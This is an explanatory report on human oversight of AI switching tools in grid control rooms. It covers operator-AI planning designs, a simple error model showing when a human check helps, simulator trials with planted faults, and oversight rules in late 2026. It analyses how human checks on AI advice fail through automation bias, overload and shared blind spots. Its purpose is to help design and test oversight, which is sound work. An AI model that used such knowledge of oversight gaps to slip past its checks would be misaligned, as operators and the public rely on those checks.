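| What the operator does | Compares scenarios and looks for patterns | Weighs cost against risk and builds up a plan | Narrows the problem and carries out a plan |
| What the AI does | Searches for plans under different forecasts | Searches again within the limits the operator sets | Searches quickly in one region |
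| Result | Sets of plans for different scenarios | A staggered set of plans | One plan |

The operator might see four forecasts for the day ahead that all predict congestion, but in different places. The operator picks two that differ, asks the software for plans for each, and has it test each plan against the other forecast. If one plan works fairly well for both, the operator can keep it ready and wait.

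Within the day, the operator sets the most effective change to one substation as the first step of the plan. The software then searches for a second change to address any remaining problems. The operator can carry out the first step and hold the second in reserve while the software keeps checking the plan against new forecasts and warns when it no longer works.

When the software is used in real time, a line has already tripped. The operator tells the software which region to search and how long the search may take, for instance less than five minutes. The software looks for an arrangement that would also withstand the loss of a second element, and the operator adopts one plan.

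This division fits the evidence on friction and comparison, which both take time. It also keeps operators involved in making the plan, which should counter passive processing. But it assumes that uncertainty is low in real time, which is true mainly of the weather. In 2003 the greatest uncertainty was about which lines were in service, and it grew through the afternoon. The real-time pattern requires the least checking at a moment when the software may be wrong about the state of the grid, so a prominent display of missing or conflicting readings would be especially useful there.

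The proposal is a design study that describes how operators could work with such a tool and sketches a screen with forecasts at the top, chosen plans in the middle and a record of searches below. It does not test the tool or provide evidence that operators would be more aware or choose better plans with it.

### One overload on two screens

An invented case shows what these choices mean in practice. It is 10:00, and a line is likely to be congested at 13:00. A tool could present its answer like this:

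> At 13:00 the export line would reach 108% of its limit after a single failure. Recommended action: open the coupler at North substation. Loading afterwards: 97%. Accept or reject?

The recommendation looks sound, and most operators would probably accept it. Now suppose the tool shows the same calculation for three forecasts, cloudy (25% likely), expected (50%) and clear (25%). Opening the coupler reduces the loading by a tenth. Redispatch reduces it by another 14 percentage points, but costs €8,000 and needs an hour's notice.

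| Option | Cloudy | Expected | Clear sky | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 96% | 108% | 124% | €0 |
| Open the coupler | 86% | 97% | 112% | €0 |
| Redispatch | 82% | 94% | 110% | €8,000 |
| Do both | 72% | 83% | 98% | €8,000 |

Below the table, the screen shows that the forecast dates from 7:00, that a new one is due at 11:30, and that the tool has not checked voltages or whether crews are working at North.

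The operator can now see that the recommended action has a one in four chance of leaving the grid insecure. Opening the coupler and ordering redispatch together would cover every case but cost €8,000. A staggered plan is cheaper. The operator prepares to open the coupler, and orders redispatch at 11:30 only if the new forecast exceeds 111% without any action, the most the coupler alone can handle. If the new forecast reliably identifies the clear-sky case, the expected cost is a quarter of €8,000, or €2,000.

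| What might be wrong | With the bare recommendation | With the compared options |
|---|---|---|
| The sky may clear | The operator has to think of it unprompted | The clear-sky column shows 112% |
| The forecast is out of date | Nothing on the screen suggests it | The time of the forecast is a reason to check the current cloud cover |
| A crew is working at North until 14:00 | The operator has to remember | The note about crews is a reason to check the schedule |
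| The network model shows a line in service that is out | The operator cannot see it | The operator cannot see it here either |

The second screen takes longer to read, and a busy operator may look only at the expected column. Even a careful operator would miss the error in the network model, because every number in the table comes from that model. To catch it, the operator needs information from outside the tool, such as a separate meter reading or a call from a neighbouring control room.

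## When does a human check make an AI-assisted control room safer?

An operator who must approve an AI tool's recommendations can stop some of its mistakes but can also reject correct advice. Whether the check makes the grid safer depends on how often each happens and how much harm each prevents or causes.

Let the AI be wrong in a share *e* of cases. The operator rejects a share *c* of its wrong recommendations and a share *f* of its correct ones. Suppose for now that rejecting wrong advice always leads to a good outcome and rejecting correct advice always causes an error. The share of cases that end in error is then

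*e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f*

Without the check it would be *e*, so the check reduces errors only if

*ec > (1 − e)f*

The table shows what happens over 10,000 recommendations if the operator catches half of the AI's errors and rejects 2% of its correct advice.

| AI error rate | Errors without the check | Errors caught | Correct advice rejected | Errors with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 200 | 205 |
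| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 |
| 3.85% | 385 | 192 | 192 | 385 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 |

If an operator rejects 50% of the AI's wrong recommendations (*c*) and 2% of its correct ones (*f*), and the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the check raises the error rate from 1% to about 2.5%. The check reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more often than *f*/(*c* + *f*), or about 3.8% of the time. For the check to reduce errors when the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the operator has to be more than 99 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one.

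Skitka's first experiment, in which students flew a simulated aircraft with an imperfect aid, provides real data for a similar calculation. If the aid had carried out its own instructions, it would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. The students who used it averaged 88.67. They correctly handled 5.64 of the 12 events in which the aid was silent or wrong, but mishandled 4.97 of the 88 in which it was right. Some of those errors were probably slips rather than deliberate refusals, but they count the same in the total. If the aid had failed half as often and the students had erred at the same rates, they would have handled about 2.5 fewer events correctly than the aid alone.

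### Better AI leaves less for people to correct

*Humanwashing* cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that found the same pattern across more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combination performed worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the people, but brought gains when it did not.

In the trials of diagnosis and patient care described earlier, doctors with an AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. A hospital therefore cannot assume that requiring a doctor to approve each of the AI's answers would make those answers more accurate.

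Grid operators may still have an advantage over those doctors because they also hear from field crews and neighbouring control rooms, whereas in many medical trials the doctor and the AI read the same case description. The averages in the meta-analysis therefore can't establish whether operators should check a switching tool, but they are a reason not to assume that a second opinion helps.

### What the simple sum leaves out

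Errors differ in cost. Suppose that rejecting a sound switching plan and ordering an unnecessary redispatch costs €8,000, while following a wrong plan costs €100,000 on average. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the operator's check stops 50 wrong plans and rejects 198 sound ones per 10,000 recommendations. It saves €5 million and costs about €1.6 million, so it is worth having even though it more than doubles the number of errors. At these rates, the check saves money whenever following a wrong plan costs more than about four times as much as rejecting a sound one. The operator's time and any delay add to the cost of the check.

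Rejecting a good plan may also do no harm, because a grid often has several secure arrangements. If operators replace a rejected good plan with another good one nine times out of ten, only about 20 of the 198 rejections cause an error. The total falls to 70 errors, below the 100 the AI would make alone. However, operators also need a good replacement when they reject a bad plan. If they find one only 80% of the time, the total rises to 80.

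Operators catch some kinds of error much more easily than others. Suppose 40 of the AI's 100 errors occur because it lacks data on where crews are working, and operators catch 95% of those. The other 60 come from a wrong network model that the operators' own displays also use, and operators catch only 5% of them, for a total of 41 errors caught. If the supplier then connects the tool to the crew schedule, the first 40 errors disappear. The operators now catch three of the remaining 60 and still reject about 199 correct recommendations. Improving the tool may therefore make a useful check harmful, even if operators are as good as before at catching each kind of error.

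A control room can limit human checks to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier proposal by Marot and others for a grid assistant that alerts the operator in advance when its confidence is low. Suppose such a tool flags 500 of its 10,000 recommendations, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. The error rate among the flagged cases is 12%, well above break-even. Checking only those cases would leave about 79 errors, compared with 100 for no check and 248 for checking everything.

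This works only if low confidence indicates error. A tool with a wrong network model could be confident and wrong, so operators still need a way to find errors among the cases it did not flag.

### What must hold for an operator to catch an error?

The share of errors caught, *c*, depends on whether the operator has time to examine the advice, information that could reveal the error, the skill to recognise it, the authority to refuse the advice, and the willingness to do so. If each condition holds 90% of the time when the previous ones do, *c* is only 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

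Operators need time for more than reading a recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, recommends allowing time for people to decide and act, and to recover from the reduced vigilance that automation can cause. In a safety-critical system, they must do all this in the time available to avoid an accident. A person could not have approved or vetoed each step during the final 22 seconds of the Spanish collapse. A company that wants people to control such events has to let them set the automatic system's limits beforehand.

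The information must also come from outside the tool, for instance from a call to a substation. The operator then needs the skill to understand what the call means for the plan.

Operators can have the formal authority to reject the tool's advice and still be discouraged from using it. If they had to write an explanation whenever they rejected advice but not when they accepted it, they would make fewer careless refusals, but they would also be more likely to accept advice they doubt. A supervisor could instead ask for brief reasons in a random sample of both acceptances and refusals. Operators also need to know that a reasonable refusal will not count against them if the advice turns out to be right.

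### Cyber operations show what happens when people cannot keep up

Security analysts already review large numbers of machine-generated warnings. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 industry report in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and judged 83% to be false. If the teams picked at random which alerts to ignore, they would miss about 511 real ones a day. Analysts do better than chance when they learn which kinds of alert are usually harmless, but they may then miss an attack that resembles one of those kinds.

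AI agents now investigate some of these alerts and write out their reasoning for an analyst to approve. This can give the analyst more to read without making the review more reliable, because the written reasoning often does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Conklin and colleagues also describe a long-running study in a working security centre, where analysts mostly used language models to understand a case and gather context, and made the final judgement themselves. The researchers recommended showing analysts evidence instead of recommendations, much as Miller proposed with evaluative AI.

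Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the amount of review to the operator's capacity. Their example is a submarine technician who monitors a network of nearly a thousand devices while performing other duties. Software would estimate the technician's workload from conditions such as nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres. It would then handle each case automatically, prompt the technician to check the riskiest step or do a full review, or send the case to specialists ashore if the submarine could communicate.

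A grid version could estimate workload from the number of outages, alarms and calls in the last ten minutes. But a grid operator is busiest when a mistake could do the most damage, so a system that just hid more alerts during busy periods would be dangerous. The submarine design tries to avoid this by estimating the threat of an attack separately from workload. A high threat lowers the threshold for alerting the technician, while a high workload suppresses only low-value alerts.

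Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their system could encourage people to approve whatever reaches them, so they want it to record every case it handles alone and regularly send people a sample of those cases. Sampling would catch few errors by itself. In the flagged-advice example, 40 errors remained among 9,500 unflagged recommendations, so a 2% sample of 190 would contain, on average, fewer than one error. Sampling would mainly give people practice and help the company estimate how often the tool fails.

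The design has no trial results yet, and its central assumption, that a submarine's surroundings predict how well its crew reviews alerts, is still a hypothesis. The alert figures are stronger evidence that a person assigned to review an AI's work may not be able to review all of it.

### How to test the check before deployment

A control room can estimate *c* and *f* in a training simulator by planting known faults in the AI's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places studies of this kind at one end of a range of possible tests, with checklists at the other end for items such as whether operators received training and whether a stop button exists. A checklist takes little effort, but a control room could satisfy every item and its operators could still miss the tool's errors. The study of GridOptions did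 not include deliberately poor plans, so it could not measure how many such plans operators would have caught.

A trial for a switching tool should include correct advice as well as several kinds of failure.

| What the tool does | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Gives wrong advice | Recommends opening a coupler because its model shows an unavailable line in service | Whether the operator rejects it, and what replaces it |
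| Gives no advice | Omits an overload without any sign of a fault | How long the operator takes to find the overload elsewhere |
| Gives advice late | Produces a plan 12 minutes into a 15-minute limit | When the operator starts working without it |
| Gives correct but unfamiliar advice | Proposes an unusual arrangement that is secure | Whether the operator rejects it without good reason |

In some runs, researchers should ask SAGAT questions shortly before the outcome, to find out at which of Endsley's three levels an operator who accepted a wrong plan made the mistake. They should leave the questions out of other runs, because the questions might prompt the operator to look. They should also record how long the crew takes to make the grid N-1 secure again, because noticing a fault helps little if recovery comes too late.

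The results need two baselines. In the first, operators work the same scenarios manually, because HFES recommends that AI in safety-critical work be at least as safe as manual operation, including when the AI fails. In the second, the AI's recommendations are carried out in the simulator without a human check. Without the second baseline, a company could show that its operators and AI do well together, but not that the operators' check contributes anything.

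Researchers need about 96 planted faults to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points. At a realistic error rate of 1%, that would take about 9,600 recommendations. Planting faults more often makes the trial practical, but operators who get a fault every few minutes will check more carefully than they would at work. Some crews should therefore get a long run of correct advice before their first fault.

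Each operator can have only one such first encounter. If all eight operators in a small control room caught it, the true catch rate could still be as low as 69%, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Several transmission system operators could pool their results if their tools and displays were similar.

Wrongful rejections are easier to study because correct advice is plentiful. If operators accepted 598 correct recommendations in a row, that would show with 95% confidence that *f* is below 0.5%, assuming the decisions were independent. Eight operators could do this with about 75 recommendations each, although decisions by the same person are unlikely to be fully independent.

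It is also unclear how long a test result remains valid. Langer and colleagues ask whether companies should repeat such tests after every software update or change of staff, and note that each test takes time and research expertise. Repeating a short test with only the most revealing faults after each major update would be a reasonable compromise. The crew schedule example shows why this test is still needed when the AI has improved.

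### Practice, staffing and fallback

Operators who rarely plan without the tool may lose the skill to do so, and a company needs to find this out before a failure. On quiet days, operators could make their own plan before opening the tool's, then compare the two. This gives them practice without putting an inferior plan into effect. Simulator sessions can cover cases too dangerous to practise on the live grid, such as losing the tool during a storm.

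HFES recommends that developers train operators in what an AI system can and cannot do, and train them again with every software update. If an update changed which switching plans the tool suggests, operators would probably need to work through cases in which the old and new versions give different plans, not just read a list of the changes.

Staffing has to match the workload when the tool stops. Suppose three operators deal with 12 cases of congestion an hour, and each case takes ten minutes with the tool. They use 120 of their 180 available minutes. If a case takes 25 minutes by hand, the same 12 cases need 300 minutes, which would take five operators, and three could handle only seven of the cases.

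The company could keep two more qualified people on call, but they might take an hour to arrive and then need time to learn the state of the grid. It could also prepare a fallback that costs less to maintain but more to use, such as cutting power transfers enough to leave no more than seven cases. Operators should know beforehand when to make that cut, because deciding during the failure would add to their work.

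*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* describes a similar approach in vehicle safety standards. Developers define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, detect when it has left them, and trigger a safe fallback. For a switching tool, those conditions might include a recent forecast, a successful state estimate and a limit on how many lines are out of service.

Stopping an AI tool halfway through a switching sequence may leave the grid less secure than it was before the first step or would have been after the last. Designers therefore need to check how secure the grid is at each intermediate step, and the screen has to show which switches have already moved. Without this information, an operator who presses the stop button could face a harder problem than the one the tool was solving.

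### What do the rules require in late 2026?

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit legal requirement for human oversight. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, reject it and stop the system safely. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that they must catch or require a trial to measure the share they do catch.

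The requirement does not yet apply to anyone who uses AI in a control room. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it for critical infrastructure, including electricity supply, to 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies should not count on another delay, because the date no longer depends on whether technical standards are ready. Systems already in use by that date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

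Many grid tools may fall outside the requirement. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines from 2026, explains that an AI system in this category is high-risk only if it is a safety component and its user is an officially designated critical entity. Software that looks for anomalies in grid stability data would count, but software that forecasts demand to optimise the grid would not, as long as separate systems handled the core safety functions.

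A tool like GridOptions is harder to classify. It reduces the cost of congestion, which is optimisation, but it also helps keep the grid N-1 secure. The amended law excludes systems used only for aspects of optimisation or user assistance that are unrelated to safety, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health or safety. A developer could therefore face a dispute about whether a bad switching plan would create that danger, or whether protection relays and the operator's own checks would prevent the harm.

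In North America, NERC's guideline on situational awareness is voluntary. Its binding training standard, PER-005, requires companies to verify that operators can perform their assigned reliability tasks. If a company listed supervising an AI tool among those tasks, it would have to verify that operators can do it, but the standard does not specify a test with planted AI errors.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The utilities must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for governing AI. The disclosures should show which companies claim to have human oversight, though a written procedure is not evidence of how well it works.

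Government advice on industrial control is similar. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from several other countries published non-binding principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical processes. The principles recommend human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms.

Nuclear regulation comes closest to requiring the evidence described above. In the 2012 edition of its review guidance, NUREG-0711, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects applicants to validate a control room design with representative crews in a realistic simulator. The scenarios include failures of instruments and displays, and the measures include crew performance, situation awareness and workload. The guidance was not written for modern AI, but a grid regulator could adapt the method by adding scenarios in which the AI's advice fails.

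| Rule or guidance | Status in late 2026 | Must users or developers show that people catch the AI's errors? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding on covered grid uses from 2 December 2027 | It requires effective oversight but sets no performance test |
| NERC's awareness guideline | Voluntary | No |
| NERC's training standard | Binding | Only if a company makes this one of the operator's verified tasks |
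| New York's order | Binding on utilities in the state | No, it asks for uses and procedures |
| CISA and partners' principles | Voluntary | No performance test |
| NUREG-0711 | Guidance for reviewing nuclear plants | It expects crew trials with equipment failures, but has no specific test of AI advice |
| HFES's recommendations | Professional advice | Yes |

European standards bodies are still working on how companies can demonstrate compliance with Article 14. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and after an accident a company could defend its choice as the best available. But if regulators required a full experiment for every tool, a small company might be unable to afford it. They could ask for planted-fault trials only where a missed error could endanger the grid, and accept a checklist for minor uses.

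### Does a "human in the loop" protect the public or absorb the blame?

Critics think the phrase often gives false assurance. *Humanwashing* compares its use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. It cites Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, who argues that policies on human oversight assume, without evidence, that people can supervise algorithms. He thinks these policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

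The law may encourage organisations to include a person whose approval changes nothing, because some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) objects to holding users accountable for an AI's performance, because they often cannot know its limits in a particular situation. It wants developers to be liable.

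There are also good reasons to keep people involved. Operators may know things about a crew, a damaged switch or a neighbour's plans that are not in any database. They can notice when a tool is optimising for the wrong goal, such as saving redispatch costs while a hospital depends on a single line. Like Skitka's students, they can also handle some events that a tool misses.

Green's criticism concerns government algorithms, many of which make decisions about individuals, and it applies only partly to a grid. *Humanwashing* accepts the word "loop" for control systems in which a person receives information from sensors and sends instructions back to equipment. Grid operators do this, and they can see within seconds whether a switching action reduced the flow, while an official who approves an algorithm's decision about a benefit claim may never learn whether it was right. But an operator in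 such a loop may still lack the time or information to question the AI's plan.

A developer chooses the algorithm and much of the display, but the grid company decides how many operators are on shift, how often they practise and how quickly they must respond. If only the developer were liable for failures, the company would have less reason to spend money on improving these conditions. Making each liable for the conditions it sets would match responsibility more closely to control.

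Suppose a company asks one operator to approve 60 recommendations an hour, and the operator approves a plan that overloads a line. The company can show that the operator had completed the training and had a stop button. But if a simulator trial had found that operators catch only 10% of wrong plans at that pace, the managers who kept the pace would bear much of the responsibility. A catch rate of 95% would instead give investigators reason to ask what was different about this case. Without a trial, they could not tell whether the operator had been careless or had missed an error that almost any operator would have missed.
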